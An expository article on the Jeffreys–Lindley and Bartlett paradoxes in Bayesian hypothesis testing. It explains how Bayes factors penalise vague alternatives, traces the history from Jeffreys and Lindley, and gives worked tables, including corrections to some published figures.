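# The Jeffreys–Lindley paradox and the penalty on vague hypotheses

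## What a Bayes factor measures

The Jeffreys–Lindley paradox is a conflict between two standard statistical methods for testing whether a quantity has one exact value, such as whether a drug's effect is zero. On the same data, a significance test can reject the exact value while a Bayesian comparison finds strong support for it. The paradox is named after Harold Jeffreys, the British geophysicist who developed the Bayesian test in the 1930s, and Dennis Lindley, the statistician whose 1957 article made the conflict famous. *History and Nature of the Jeffreys-Lindley Paradox* (Wagenmakers and Ly, 2021) traces it back to Jeffreys's first paper developing such tests, in 1935. The conflict arises from a general feature of Bayesian comparison: when two hypotheses both fit the data, the one that allowed more possibilities scores worse.

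### From prior odds to posterior odds

The odds on a hypothesis are its probability divided by the probability that it is false, so a probability of 0.8 makes odds of 4 to 1. When two hypotheses compete and one of them must be true, their prior odds are the ratio of their probabilities before the data come in, and their posterior odds are the same ratio afterwards. Write H0 and H1 for the hypotheses and D for the data. Bayes's theorem gives the posterior probability of each as P(D | H) × P(H) / P(D). Dividing one by the other makes P(D) cancel:

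$$\frac{P(H_0\mid D)}{P(H_1\mid D)}=\frac{P(D\mid H_0)}{P(D\mid H_1)}\times\frac{P(H_0)}{P(H_1)}$$

The ratio in the middle is the Bayes factor. In *Bayes Factors*, the standard review of the method, Kass and Raftery (1995) explain that the posterior odds equal the Bayes factor times the prior odds. When H0 is in the numerator, the ratio is written BF01, and a value above 1 favours H0. BF10 is its inverse.

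The same Bayes factor applies whatever the prior odds were. A factor of 20 turns even odds into 20 to 1, a probability of about 95%, and it turns odds of 1 to 100 into 1 to 5, a probability of about 17%. Anyone who reads the 20 as the posterior odds is assuming, perhaps unknowingly, that the prior odds were even. In court this mistake is one form of the prosecutor's fallacy. *The Prosecutor's Fallacy and Expert Testimony* (2025) works through a case in which the evidence is 101 times as probable under the prosecution's hypothesis as under the defence's. The prior odds on the prosecution's hypothesis are 1 to 505 million, so the posterior odds are about 1 to 5 million.

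Kass and Raftery suggest labels for Bayes factors of different sizes. A Bayes factor from 1 to 3 is worth no more than a bare mention, 3 to 20 is positive evidence, 20 to 150 is strong, and above 150 is very strong. These are rough guidelines, and the standard can depend on the setting. They mention an argument that forensic evidence alone should be enough to convict only if the posterior odds of guilt are 1,000 or more.

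### The marginal likelihood

All of this assumes that each hypothesis gives the data a definite probability. Some do. A fair coin gives four heads in five tosses a probability of 5/32, or 0.156. But "the coin is biased" gives four heads no probability at all until someone settles how biased the coin might be. The open quantity, here the chance of heads, is a free parameter, and the probability of the data at one particular value of it is the likelihood of that value. To get a single number for the whole hypothesis one needs a parameter prior, which is a distribution over the parameter's values fixed before the data. The marginal likelihood is the average of the likelihoods with the parameter prior as weights:

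$$P(D\mid H)=\int P(D\mid\theta,H)\,\pi(\theta\mid H)\,d\theta$$

Here θ is the parameter and π its prior. Where the parameter has only a few possible values, the integral is a sum.

*Statistical methods for linguistic research* (2016), a tutorial, gives an example that compares a biased coin with a fair one. The biased coin's chance of heads is either 0.1, with prior probability 0.4, or 0.8, with prior probability 0.6. Four heads in five tosses have a likelihood of 0.00045 at the low value and 0.41 at the high one, so the marginal likelihood is 0.4 × 0.00045 + 0.6 × 0.41, or about 0.25. The likelihood for the fair coin is 0.156, which gives a Bayes factor of about 1.6 in favor of the biased coin. The Bayes factor would have been 2.6 with all of the prior on 0.8, and it is lower here because the 40% placed on 0.1 adds almost nothing to the marginal likelihood.

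Kass and Raftery stress that the marginal likelihood is calculated by integrating over the parameter rather than maximising over it. Allowing more parameter values can therefore lower a hypothesis's score, which could never happen if it were scored by its best-fitting value. They also describe the marginal likelihood as the probability of the observed data, calculated before any data were available. So the Bayes factor compares how well the two hypotheses predicted the data, and one can use it that way without believing that either is true.

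### Two hypotheses about a row of cells

Suppose an experiment produces a result in one of a row of numbered cells, and the free parameter is the cell's number. Hypothesis A spreads its prior evenly over cells 41 to 45, so each gets probability 1/5. Hypothesis B spreads its prior evenly over cells 1 to 100, so each gets 1/100. The likelihood is 1 for the cell in which the result falls and 0 for every other cell, so the marginal likelihood of each hypothesis is the prior probability it gave to the cell where the result fell.

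| Result | Probability under A | Probability under B | Bayes factor for A over B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cell 43, B covers 1 to 100 | 1/5 | 1/100 | 20 |
| Cell 43, B covers 1 to 1,000 | 1/5 | 1/1,000 | 200 |
| Cell 60, B covers 1 to 100 | 0 | 1/100 | 0 |

Both hypotheses allowed cell 43, and each contains a value that fits the result perfectly. The Bayes factor favors A by 20 to 1 only because B also allowed 95 cells that A ruled out. If B covers 1,000 cells, the same result favors A by 200 to 1, even though B's best fit is just as good. On Kass and Raftery's labels, the evidence has moved from the border of "strong" to "very strong" with no new observations. On a scale with no upper end, this penalty has no limit, which is known as Bartlett's paradox. In *On the Mathematics of the Jeffreys-Lindley Paradox*, Villa and Walker (2015) describe it as the posterior probability of an exact hypothesis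 tending to one as the variance of its rival's prior goes to infinity.

A result in cell 60 refutes A because A gave that cell no probability, and no prior odds short of certainty can change that. A has an advantage in cell 43 because it concentrates its probability on a few cells, which also means that a result in any other cell refutes it. If B is true and covers 100 cells, the result has a 95% chance of refuting A and a 5% chance of landing in one of A's cells, where the Bayes factor misleadingly favors A by 20 to 1.

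### Prior odds and parameter priors

The word "prior" has two meanings in these calculations. The prior odds compare the probability of one whole hypothesis with that of another. The parameter prior divides a single hypothesis's probability among the values it allows. Nothing in the table above depends on the prior odds between A and B. Someone who started with prior odds of 1 to 20 on A against B would end at even odds after a result in cell 43, and would still agree that the Bayes factor was 20.

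An example in MacKay's *Model Comparison and Occam's Razor* (2003) shows how strongly parameter priors alone can affect a Bayes factor. The data are the numbers −1, 3, 7, 11. One hypothesis is that each number is the previous one plus a fixed whole number. The other is that a cubic formula with three fractional coefficients produces each number from the previous one, and some choice of fractions reproduces the sequence exactly. MacKay lets the starting number and the added number each be any whole number from −50 to 50, so the simple rule gives the sequence a probability of 1/101 × 1/101, or about 0.0001. The cubic rule spreads its probability over the same starting numbers and far more combinations of fractions, so it gives the sequence a probability of about 2.5 × 10⁻¹². The data therefore favour the simple rule by about forty million to one, even though MacKay gives the two rules equal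 prior odds. He grants that the figure depends on subjective assumptions about the parameters but holds that the details do not change the direction of the effect. That is easy to accept for this pair of rules, though forty million to one is an unusually large margin.

The line between the two priors depends on what counts as a single hypothesis. In *Technical Explanation of Technical Explanation*, the essayist Eliezer Yudkowsky imagines an experiment whose result is a whole number from 0 to 99. A precise theory gives 51 a probability of 90%. A vague theory gives the fifties a total of 90%, or 9% for each number. A result of 51 therefore favours the precise theory by 10 to 1. But there are a hundred such precise theories, one for each number, and only ten vague ones, one for each block of ten. If the precise theories as a group start out as plausible as the vague ones as a group, each precise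 theory starts with a tenth of the probability of each vague one. A single result of 51 then makes the precise theory for 51 and the vague theory for the fifties equally probable.

One could also treat "the same number every time" as one hypothesis, with the number as its free parameter. Its marginal likelihood for a result of 51 is then 1/100, the same as that of "the same block every time", so the Bayes factor between them is 1. Both treatments give the same final probabilities. The first puts the penalty for not knowing the number in the prior odds, and the second puts it in the parameter prior. A Bayes factor therefore means little unless one knows which hypotheses it compares and which parameters each leaves free.

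In parameter estimation, a large data set usually outweighs the prior. But *Workflow Techniques for the Robust Use of Bayes Factors* (2021) warns that priors still influence the marginal likelihood, and therefore the Bayes factor, even when the data are strongly informative. More data narrow the range of parameter values that fit, but the marginal likelihood is an average over the prior, so it still depends on how much probability the prior placed near those values.

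### Significance tests

The other side of the paradox, which does not use Bayes factors, starts with an estimate of some quantity, such as the average difference between two groups of patients. The estimate's standard error, s, measures how far such estimates typically fall from the true value across repeated samples, and it shrinks as the sample grows. A null hypothesis proposes a value for the quantity, often zero, and z is the distance of the estimate from that value in standard errors. If the null value is zero, an estimate of 0.6 with a standard error of 0.3 has z = 2.

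The p-value is the probability, if the null is true, of a result at least as extreme as the one observed. Researchers reject the null when the p-value falls below a threshold called the significance level. For an estimate with a normal distribution, z = 1.96 in either direction gives p = 0.05. Wagenmakers and Ly quote Ronald Fisher, who promoted the method in the early twentieth century, recommending that point as a convenient limit, and researchers have mostly kept to it.

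A small p-value does not mean that the null is improbable. The American Statistical Association's position, given in *The ASA's Statement on p-Values* (Wasserstein and Lazar, 2016), is that a p-value describes the data in relation to a hypothesis and is not the probability that the hypothesis is true. P-values and Bayes factors also cannot be freely converted into each other, though researchers do it. *Bayesian Model Comparison and Significance* (2025) reports that nearly every paper on exoplanet atmospheres that used Bayes factors had converted them into "sigmas", the physicist's unit for z, by an invalid inversion of a published formula. This turned a Bayes factor of 23 into 3 sigma, which ordinarily corresponds to a p-value of about 0.003. With even prior odds, however, a Bayes factor of 23 leaves the losing model with a probability of about 4%.

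A p-value needs no prior on the parameter because its calculation uses only the null hypothesis, which fixes the parameter's value. A Bayes factor also uses the probability of the data under the alternative, which allows more than one value. That probability is undefined until a prior assigns weights to those values.

### Point nulls and improper priors

A point null hypothesis fixes the parameter at one exact value, so its marginal likelihood is the likelihood at that value. In BF01, only the alternative's marginal likelihood is averaged over the tested parameter, so any penalty for leaving that parameter open applies only to the alternative.

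The prior that does this averaging can be proper or improper. A proper prior has a total mass of 1, like the even spread over 1,000 cells. An improper prior has infinite mass. The usual example is a uniform prior over the whole real line, where any constant height c, however small, adds up to infinity. Statisticians often use such priors in estimation to avoid favouring any value, and often without harm, because c appears both above and below the line in Bayes's theorem and cancels. In a test of a point null θ₀ it appears only once:

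$$\mathrm{BF01}=\frac{P(D\mid\theta_0)}{c\int P(D\mid\theta)\,d\theta}$$

Halving c doubles the Bayes factor. A proper prior must have a total mass of 1, which would fix c, but no rescaling can reduce an infinite mass to 1, so c stays arbitrary and the Bayes factor can take any positive value. *On the Jeffreys-Lindley's paradox* (2013) interprets the paradox partly as a sign of this difficulty with improper priors, alongside the better-known split between Bayesian and frequentist statistics (the school to which significance tests belong). A test of a point null therefore can't use the prior that looks most neutral in estimation, and needs a proper prior with a definite width.

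## The Jeffreys–Lindley paradox: fixed p-value, growing sample

A proper prior with a definite width is enough to produce the paradox. If that prior stays fixed while larger and larger samples all give the same p-value, say 0.05, the Bayes factor in favour of the point null grows without bound. The same happens for any other fixed p-value, however small. Berger and Sellke (1987) state the equivalent result that, with the prior and p-value fixed, the posterior probability of the null goes to 1 as the sample grows.

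### The formula for a normal mean

We take n measurements from a normal distribution with unknown mean θ and known standard deviation σ. Their average, x̄, is normally distributed around θ with standard error s = σ/√n. The null hypothesis is that θ = θ₀, and the alternative gives θ a normal prior centred on θ₀ with standard deviation τ. The z-statistic is z = (x̄ − θ₀)/s.

The null fixes θ, so its marginal likelihood is the height of the normal curve around θ₀:

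$$P(\bar x\mid H_0)=\frac{1}{\sqrt{2\pi}\,s}\,e^{-z^2/2}$$

Under the alternative, x̄ differs from θ₀ for two reasons. The true mean differs from θ₀, with variance τ², and the average differs from the true mean, with variance s². Both differences are normal and independent, so their variances add, and x̄ has a normal distribution around θ₀ with variance τ² + s². This gives the same answer as integrating over the prior. Since (x̄ − θ₀)² is z²s²,

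$$P(\bar x\mid H_1)=\frac{1}{\sqrt{2\pi(\tau^2+s^2)}}\,\exp\!\left[-\frac{z^2}{2}\cdot\frac{s^2}{\tau^2+s^2}\right]$$

Divide the first by the second. The factors in front leave √((τ² + s²)/s²), and the exponents combine because 1 − s²/(τ² + s²) equals τ²/(τ² + s²):

$$\mathrm{BF01}=\sqrt{1+\frac{\tau^2}{s^2}}\;\exp\!\left[-\frac{z^2}{2}\cdot\frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+s^2}\right]$$

The exponential factor lowers the Bayes factor in favor of the null when the estimate is far from the null value. At a fixed z, it never falls below exp(−z²/2), which is 0.146 when z = 1.96. The square-root factor grows without limit, roughly as √n, so in large samples four times as much data doubles the Bayes factor.

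A common choice is τ = σ, the unit-information prior, which carries about as much information as one observation. Then τ²/s² equals n. In the table, z stays at 1.96, so p stays at 0.05, while n grows. The third column is the alternative's marginal likelihood divided by the likelihood of the best-fitting value of θ. For the null, the same ratio is 0.146 in every row.

| n | Distance of estimate from null | Alternative's average ÷ best fit | BF01 | Null's posterior at even prior odds |
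|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.620σ | 0.253 | 0.58 | 37% |
| 100 | 0.196σ | 0.098 | 1.5 | 60% |
| 10,000 | 0.0196σ | 0.0100 | 14.7 | 94% |
| 16,818 | 0.0151σ | 0.0077 | 19 | 95% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.00196σ | 0.0010 | 146 | 99.3% |

With ten observations, the data mildly favour the alternative. The two hypotheses are equally probable at about 42 observations, and at 16,818 the null has a posterior probability of 95%, even though a significance test rejects it at the 5% level. Christian Robert gives the 16,818 figure in *On the Jeffreys-Lindley's paradox* and adds that 164 observations are enough to reach 95% if the null starts out ten times as probable as the alternative.

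### Why the alternative loses ground

The standard error shrinks as the sample grows, so z can stay at 1.96 only if the estimate moves towards the null. The null's likelihood stays at 0.146 of the maximum, but less and less of the alternative's prior lies on values that predict the estimate well. About 16% of the prior lies within two standard errors of the estimate with 100 observations, and 1.6% with 10,000. The rest of the prior adds almost nothing to the alternative's average likelihood.

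Scoring the alternative by its best-fitting value instead would remove the paradox, and the alternative would win by 6.8 to 1 in every row. But it would then win on any data, except for a tie when the estimate falls exactly on θ₀. Wagenmakers and Ly call the best-fitting value cherry-picked, since one can choose it only after seeing the result. Jeffreys described the averaging as an allowance for selection. He argued that if a parameter might have been anywhere in a long range, finding it within about a standard error of zero would be a remarkable coincidence.

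### Good's coin

The British statistician I. J. Good made the point without using a prior. His method is to ask a student who trusts p-values to name one specific alternative to a fair coin, say a 57% chance of heads, and then to choose a number of tosses so large that a result close to 50% heads is still significant. In an example that Wagenmakers and Ly quote, 8,517 heads in 16,700 tosses give a p-value just under 0.01. The coin came up heads 51% of the time, much closer to 50% than to 57%. This result is more than 10⁵¹ times as probable if the coin is fair as it is if the chance of heads is 57%.

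When the sample is smaller, a result with the same p-value fits a much wider range of alternatives better than it fits a fair coin. For example, 63 heads in 100 tosses also has a p-value of about 0.01, and any chance of heads between 0.50 and about 0.75 fits that result better than a fair coin does. With 16,700 tosses, only values between 0.50 and 0.52 fit better.

The student could still switch to 51%, which beats the fair coin by about 28 to 1. Good's argument shows that any rival named in advance loses in a large enough sample, but scoring all the rivals together still requires weights. Good ruled out the student's move with a second example, a bag with a known number of balls, some white and some black. Wagenmakers and Ly simplify it to ten balls, with five white as the null, so the nearest rivals have four or six. Draws of 120 white in 200, 429 in 780 and 9,690 in 19,000 (with replacement)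 all have p-values of about 0.006. The first result favours six white balls over five by about 56 to 1, the second is nearly neutral, and the third favours five by about 10¹³⁵ to 1.

### Jeffreys's rule and the orbit of Venus

Jeffreys came to the problem from seismology, where he fitted curves to the travel times of earthquake waves and had to decide whether to keep the last term of a polynomial. In a 1934 letter he told Fisher that the usual practice was to keep a term if it reached some arbitrary multiple of its standard error, and that there ought to be a rule with some argument behind it. The rule he published a year later did not use a constant multiple. For one common problem, a 1936 paper put the break-even point, where BF01 is 1, at √(ln(2n/π)) standard errors. This is 1.36 for 10 observations, 2.04 for 100, 2.96 for 10,000 and 3.33 for 100,000. Jeffreys warned that anyone who rejects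 the null hypothesis at two standard errors in the largest of these samples will sometimes accept an effect that the data have made less probable.

Jeffreys had a real case, in which 12,319 observations of Venus showed an excess motion of its node, the point where its orbit crosses the plane of the Earth's orbit. The excess was 3.5 standard errors from zero, with a p-value of about 0.0004, and if genuine it contradicted Einstein's law of gravitation. Jeffreys's test favoured chance by about 6 to 1, but that result requires a wide prior. If the normal formula above applies, τ = σ gives a BF01 of about 0.24, which is 4 to 1 in favour of the anomaly, and a BF01 of 6 requires a τ of about 25σ. Jeffreys wrote to Fisher that there was "not much to spare".

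Fisher's answer was ambiguous. The astronomer Arthur Eddington had dismissed the anomaly as the largest of 15 such quantities, and Fisher was inclined to accept Eddington's judgement. But even after allowing for all 15 quantities, the p-value was 0.006, which Fisher thought easily small enough to claim significance. Jeffreys replied that they would disagree only "once in a blue moon".

Lindley later credited Jeffreys with noticing the difference between the two methods but thought he had not emphasised it. Wagenmakers and Ly reply with quotations from 16 articles and two books published between 1935 and 1957. Almost every Bayes factor that Jeffreys proposed has a factor of √n outside the exponential, and he repeatedly printed tables of its effect. In 1939 he called the growing support for the null "a satisfactory feature", because a more thorough search that still finds nothing should count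 for more. This is strong evidence that he regarded the result as central to his theory. But Lindley was right about the tone, since Jeffreys also wrote in the 1939 book that the two methods would very rarely lead to opposite decisions.

### Lindley's 1957 article

In *A Statistical Paradox*, Lindley (1957) put some prior probability on the null and spread the rest evenly over an interval around it. He showed that for any significance level α and any such prior probability of the null, there is a sample size at which a result is just significant at α but the null has a posterior probability of 1 − α. At the 5% level, the null's posterior probability is 95%. The strength of the evidence from a 5% result therefore depends on the sample size. Fisher had claimed the opposite in 1934, writing that an accurately calculated p-value already makes full allowance for sample size.

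Lindley's limit holds, but his arithmetic needs some care. He left the interval's length out of his formula, as the statistician M. S. Bartlett pointed out the same year, so his numbers apply only to an interval one σ long. With even prior odds and a p-value of 0.05, the null's posterior in his table is 37% for 100 observations, 85% for 10,000 and 95% for 100,000. The entries for five or fewer observations run from 5.5% to 11.6%, which no proper prior can produce, since even an alternative with all its prior on the best-fitting value would leave the null with 13%. He also wrote that 1,600 trials of a telepathy experiment, if just significant at 5%, would raise belief in the null to 95%, but by his formula it would take about 17,000.

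He attributes the conflict to the two methods using different parts of the same curve. A p-value is an area in the curve's tails, whereas a Bayes factor uses only the curve's height at the observed result. An experimenter who finds z = 1.96 knows that the estimate lies exactly on the edge of the rejection region. In a large sample, most of the parameter values allowed by the alternative would have put the estimate far beyond that edge.

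Lindley thought the weakest point was assigning a substantial prior probability to one exact value, and he defended it with an example from genetics. Two genes on different chromosomes are inherited independently, so the parameter that measures their linkage is exactly 1/2. If there are k chromosomes of similar length, the chance that two genes lie on different ones is about (k − 1)/k, so the single value 1/2 has a large prior probability. He conceded that in other cases, perhaps the more common ones, the real question is whether a treatment has little or no effect.

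The paradox also explained why Bayes factors can ignore the rule for when to stop collecting data, which had puzzled people because it looks like a serious flaw. An experimenter who keeps collecting data until the result is significant at 5% will succeed eventually, even if the null is true. But reaching significance will then take a large sample on average, and in a large sample a just-significant result favours the null.

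Wagenmakers and Ly show that the conflict can arise without a significance test. For a normal mean with a flat prior, the one-sided p-value equals the posterior probability that the effect has the opposite sign to the estimate. They hold that probability at about 2%, which makes a positive effect 48 times as probable as a negative one, and increase the sample size. BF01 is 1/2 with 20 observations, 1 with 82, and 2 with 332. With a large enough sample, the same Bayesian can be confident both that there is no effect and that the effect is positive if there is one. These beliefs are consistent because the second assumes that the effect isn't zero.

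### What happens when the null is false

In practice, nobody can hold z fixed while collecting more data. If the null is true, z has a standard normal distribution at every sample size. Its magnitude rarely exceeds 2 or 3, so the factor of √n moves the Bayes factor towards the null. If the null is false and the true mean is a distance d from it, z grows roughly as d√n/σ. The exponential then shrinks as exp(−nd²/2σ²), which soon outweighs the growth of √n. Robert stresses that the Bayes factor is therefore consistent, meaning that with enough data it settles on the right hypothesis. *Resolving Jeffreys-Lindley Paradox* (2025) also notes that z cannot keep one finite value as n grows if the null is false.

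In an example from Lindley's article, a Mrs Stewart guessed cards in 37,100 trials, each with a 1-in-5 chance of success. She scored 9,410 hits, where chance predicts 7,420. This is almost 26 standard errors from the null, and Lindley put the null's posterior probability at around 10⁻¹⁴⁰ despite the large sample. His calculation compares chance only with a different success rate, which cheating would produce as readily as telepathy.

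Consistency describes what happens as the sample size grows without limit, and a small effect may need a large sample to show. Suppose the true mean is 0.05σ from the null, τ = σ, and z takes its expected value at each sample size. The Bayes factor then favours the false null by about 9 to 1 at 100 observations and 12 to 1 at 400. At 4,000 it favours the alternative, and by 10,000 it does so by about 2,700 to 1.

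Robert concludes that a constant z in a growing sample is of no statistical interest. This answers the objection that Bayes factors always end up favoring the null. It is less helpful to a researcher who has one sample of 16,818 and a z of 1.96, because the two methods still give conflicting results for those data. A frequentist can avoid much of the conflict by lowering the significance threshold as the sample grows. Jeffreys suggested this in 1938, and Egon Pearson, who with Jerzy Neyman had founded the theory of tests based on error rates, called it quite legitimate in 1953. Lowering the threshold means giving up the idea that a given p-value always represents the same amount of evidence.

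### How large and how common

Lovric (2025), in *What the Jeffreys–Lindley Paradox Really Is*, calculates how large a sample must be for a result just significant at level α to leave the null with a posterior probability of 1 − α, which is Lindley's standard for the conflict. He assumes even prior odds and gives one column for Lindley's uniform prior and another for a normal prior with τ = σ. The last column here shows the normal case recomputed from the formula above.

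| α | Posterior of null | Lovric, uniform prior | Lovric, normal prior | Normal prior, recomputed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 95% | 105,685 | 16,816 | 16,800 |
| 0.04 | 96% | 245,701 | 39,098 | 39,100 |
| 0.03 | 97% | 728,954 | 116,011 | 116,000 |
| 0.02 | 98% | 3,380,074 | 537,945 | 538,000 |
| 0.01 | 99% | 46,875,786 | 2,195,961 | 7,460,000 |
| 0.005 | 99.5% | 657,481,111 | 104,625,626 | 104,600,000 |

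Recalculation confirms all of the uniform entries and all but one of the normal ones. The formula that Lovric prints for BF01 is its inverse, but the sample sizes come from the correct formula. The normal entry for 0.01 is wrong and should be about 7.46 million. Lovric's figure matches z = 2.326, the value for the 0.02 level, but the 0.01 level requires 2.576. The sample sizes rise steeply down each column partly because Lindley's definition requires a higher posterior probability for the null at each stricter level. With a normal prior and a result at p = 0.01, the null's posterior probability reaches 95% at about 275,000 observations.

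Lovric argues that Jeffreys was too optimistic in calling such conflicts very rare, since genetic studies and social media companies now work with millions or billions of observations. But the table gives the sample size at which a conflict becomes possible, and its frequency depends on how often z lands in the range where the two methods disagree. With 16,818 observations and τ = σ, that range runs from 1.96 to about 3.12 on either side of zero. z falls in it in 4.8% of samples if the null is true, and in only 0.7% if the true mean comes from the alternative's prior. Jeffreys's "very rare" fairly describes the second case. Conflicts are much more common if real effects are mostly tiny. A true mean 0.015σ from the null puts z in this range in about 37% of samples of this size, and in each of them the Bayes factor favours a null that is false.

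## Bartlett's paradox: fixed data, widening prior

Widening the alternative's parameter prior while the data stay fixed also shifts the Bayes factor towards the null. BF01 grows without limit as the prior widens, however far the estimate lies from the null. This is Bartlett's paradox, named after M. S. Bartlett, who corrected Lindley's article in 1957.

### The missing length

Lindley had spread the alternative's prior evenly over an interval of length I, so its height is 1/I, the factor that Bartlett restored. With the estimate well inside the interval, the corrected Bayes factor is

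$$\mathrm{BF01}=\frac{I}{\sqrt{2\pi}\,s}\;e^{-z^2/2}$$

Doubling the interval's length doubles the Bayes factor in favour of the null. Bartlett thought the whole real line was the most natural range for an unknown mean. But the length I is then infinite, and the null has a posterior probability of 1 whatever the data, which he called a "silly answer". Cousins (2014), in *The Jeffreys-Lindley Paradox and Discovery Criteria in High Energy Physics*, quotes Bartlett's complaint that restoring the interval's length makes the null's posterior probability "much more arbitrary".

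The statistician Maurice Kendall added an editorial note saying that Lindley agreed and apologised, but that the slip affected neither his general argument nor his examples. Kendall was right about the argument, because BF01 still grows as √n for any fixed length. He was also right about the telepathy example, because a success rate must lie between 0 and 1, so the length is 1 and dividing by it changes nothing. But Lindley's table depends on the length. Widening the interval from 1σ to 10σ raises its figure for 100 observations from 37% to 85%.

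Jeffreys had seen the problem in 1935. Wagenmakers and Ly quote his remark that, if we know nothing about the range of possible values, it is effectively infinite, and no number of observations will let us infer a difference. On the same page he wrote that the range matters only through its logarithm and need not be known very accurately. The two remarks are compatible. By the formula above, the data favour the alternative only if z exceeds √(2 ln(I/(s√(2π)))). This threshold is 2.7 for a range 100 standard errors long, 3.5 for 1,000 and 4.1 for 10,000. Each of these tenfold increases raises the threshold by less than one standard error, and the threshold becomes infinite only if the range does.

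### One result, six prior widths

Suppose an estimate lies 2.5 standard errors from the null, so that p is about 0.012, and the alternative has a normal prior centred on the null value. The Bayes factor for a normal mean then depends on the prior width only through τ/s, the width in standard errors. Only this width changes in the table. The last column gives the estimated distance of the true mean from the null under the alternative, in standard errors. *The Bayesian Way* (Sosa, Martínez and Cruz-Reyes, 2025) gives the formula for the posterior mean as an average of the prior's centre and the sample mean, each weighted by its precision. Here the distance is 2.5 × τ²/(τ² + s²).

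| τ/s | BF01 | Null's posterior at even prior odds | Alternative's average ÷ best fit | Estimated distance from null |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 23% | 0.148 | 1.25 |
| 2.3 | 0.18 | 15% | 0.243 | 2.10 |
| 10 | 0.46 | 31% | 0.096 | 2.48 |
| 22.6 | 1.0 | 50% | 0.044 | 2.50 |
| 100 | 4.4 | 81% | 0.010 | 2.50 |
| 1,000 | 44 | 98% | 0.001 | 2.50 |

The data favour the alternative most strongly, by 5.5 to 1, when its prior has a width of about 2.3 standard errors. A narrower prior keeps most of its mass too close to the null to predict the estimate well. A wider one puts more of its mass on values far beyond the estimate, and at a width of 1,000 standard errors the same data favour the null by 44 to 1.

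Once the prior is much wider than the standard error, it is nearly flat over the values that fit the data. The alternative's average likelihood is then close to its best-fitting likelihood multiplied by s/τ. This multiplier is called the Occam factor, after the principle that one should prefer the simpler of two explanations. In the table, the fourth column is already close to s/τ at a width of 10. The null has no Occam factor, but its likelihood is only e^(−z²/2), or 0.044, times that of the best-fitting value. The best-fitting value therefore has about 23 times the null's likelihood, and the alternative's average likelihood exceeds the null's only while the Occam factor is greater than about 1/23.

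The shape of the prior changes the penalty by a constant factor. A uniform prior has a lower density at its centre than a wide normal prior with the same standard deviation, so its penalty is about 38% larger when the estimate is near the null. Doubling the width of either prior halves the Occam factor.

As the prior widens from 10 to 1,000 standard errors, the estimate moves only from 2.48 to 2.50, but BF01 rises from 0.46, which favors the alternative, to 44, which favors the null. Widening an already wide prior lowers its height by almost the same proportion at every value near the estimate. Like the arbitrary constant in an improper prior, this common factor cancels in estimation but not in a test of a point null. The prior affects the estimate much only when it is narrow. At τ = s, it pulls the estimate halfway to the null.

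Cousins remarks that the Bayes factor's dependence on the prior width can surprise people who are used to Bayesian estimation. He adds that introductions to the Bayes factor may deepen the surprise, because they often present it as the number that multiplies the prior odds, which suggests that only the prior odds are subjective. A researcher who widens a prior to assume less may therefore not notice that the change favours the null. Bowater (2025), in *Analogy making as the basis of statistical inference*, calls making a prior more diffuse a "questionable procedure" for weakening prior information.

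### The flip point

The width at which the verdict changes is the flip point, and Lovric (2025), in *The Bayes factor reversal paradox*, derives an exact equation for it. Write k for τ²/s². When k is 0, the alternative's prior sits entirely on the null value, so the two hypotheses make the same prediction and BF01 is 1. If z is greater than 1 in either direction, BF01 falls as k rises, reaches its minimum at k = z² − 1, and then climbs without limit. On the way up it passes 1 exactly once, at a value k* that satisfies

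$$(1+k^*)\ln(1+k^*)=z^2k^*$$

The equation comes from setting the logarithm of BF01 to zero. If z is 1 or less, BF01 never falls below 1, so the data favour the null at every prior width. For larger z, the flip point, measured in standard errors, is close to e^(z²/2), the likelihood ratio of the best-fitting value to the null. The table below uses Lovric's formulas.

| z | p-value | Best width, τ/s | Largest lead for the alternative | Flip point, τ/s |
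|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.134 | 1.1 | 1.2 to 1 | 2.4 |
| 2 | 0.046 | 1.7 | 2.2 to 1 | 7.0 |
| 2.5 | 0.012 | 2.3 | 5.5 to 1 | 22.6 |
| 3 | 0.003 | 2.8 | 18 to 1 | 90 |
| 4 | 0.00006 | 3.9 | 450 to 1 | 3,000 |
| 5 | 0.0000006 | 4.9 | 33,000 to 1 | 270,000 |

The choice of prior width can favour the null far more than the alternative. With z = 2, no normal prior centred on the null value can make the data favour the alternative by more than about 2.2 to 1, while a wide enough one can make them favour the null by any amount. But the width needed before the data favour the null rises very steeply with z. At z = 5, the prior has to be about 270,000 standard errors wide.

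Lovric illustrates the reversal with 50 observations whose standard deviation is 1 and a z of 2. The reversal occurs at τ = 0.99. An analyst who chooses τ = 0.8 gets a BF01 of 0.83 and favours the alternative, while a colleague who chooses τ = 1.5 gets 1.47 and favours the null. If the mean is not zero, they would estimate it as 0.27 and 0.28. Lovric found the same behaviour with a Cauchy prior, which has heavier tails than a normal prior. The default Cauchy prior in two widely used statistical packages gives a BF01 of almost exactly 1 on these data.

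In this example, the two analysts reach opposite but very weak conclusions. With even prior odds, one gives the null a probability of 45% and the other gives it 59%, and both Bayes factors fall in Kass and Raftery's category "not worth more than a bare mention". The disagreement is more serious with 5,000 observations and z = 1.96, where BF01 is 0.62 at τ = 0.05 and 20.7 at τ = 2. The analyst with the narrower prior would barely lean towards an effect, while the analyst with the wider prior would report strong evidence that there is none.

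Lovric presents the reversal as a conflict within Bayesian inference, because the two analysts use identical data to test identical hypotheses. This is correct if the alternative states only that the mean is not zero. But the marginal likelihood also depends on the parameter prior, and in the second case one prior puts typical effects at around a twentieth of a standard deviation and the other at around two standard deviations. If the prior is part of the hypothesis, the analysts have tested different alternatives and their answers do not contradict each other. They would still have to say which alternative the scientific question was about.

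### How large the penalty can get

The penalty for vagueness has a limit when the number of possible outcomes is finite. Suppose a question has K possible answers and a vague hypothesis gives each a probability of 1/K. A rival hypothesis can give the correct answer a probability of at most 1, so the Bayes factor against the vague hypothesis is at most K. For a yes-or-no question the limit is 2, so a vague hypothesis that starts at even odds with its rival still has a probability of at least one third after the answer is known.

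The factors multiply over several questions. A hypothesis that independently assigns even odds to each of ten yes-or-no questions loses by a factor of 1,024 to a rival that predicted all ten answers with certainty. The loss can be much smaller if the questions share an unknown parameter. Suppose a hypothesis assigns all ten questions the same unknown chance of a yes, with a uniform prior between 0 and 1. Each yes then raises the probability of another, so ten in a row have a probability of 1/11, and the hypothesis loses by only 11 to 1 to a rival that predicted them with certainty.

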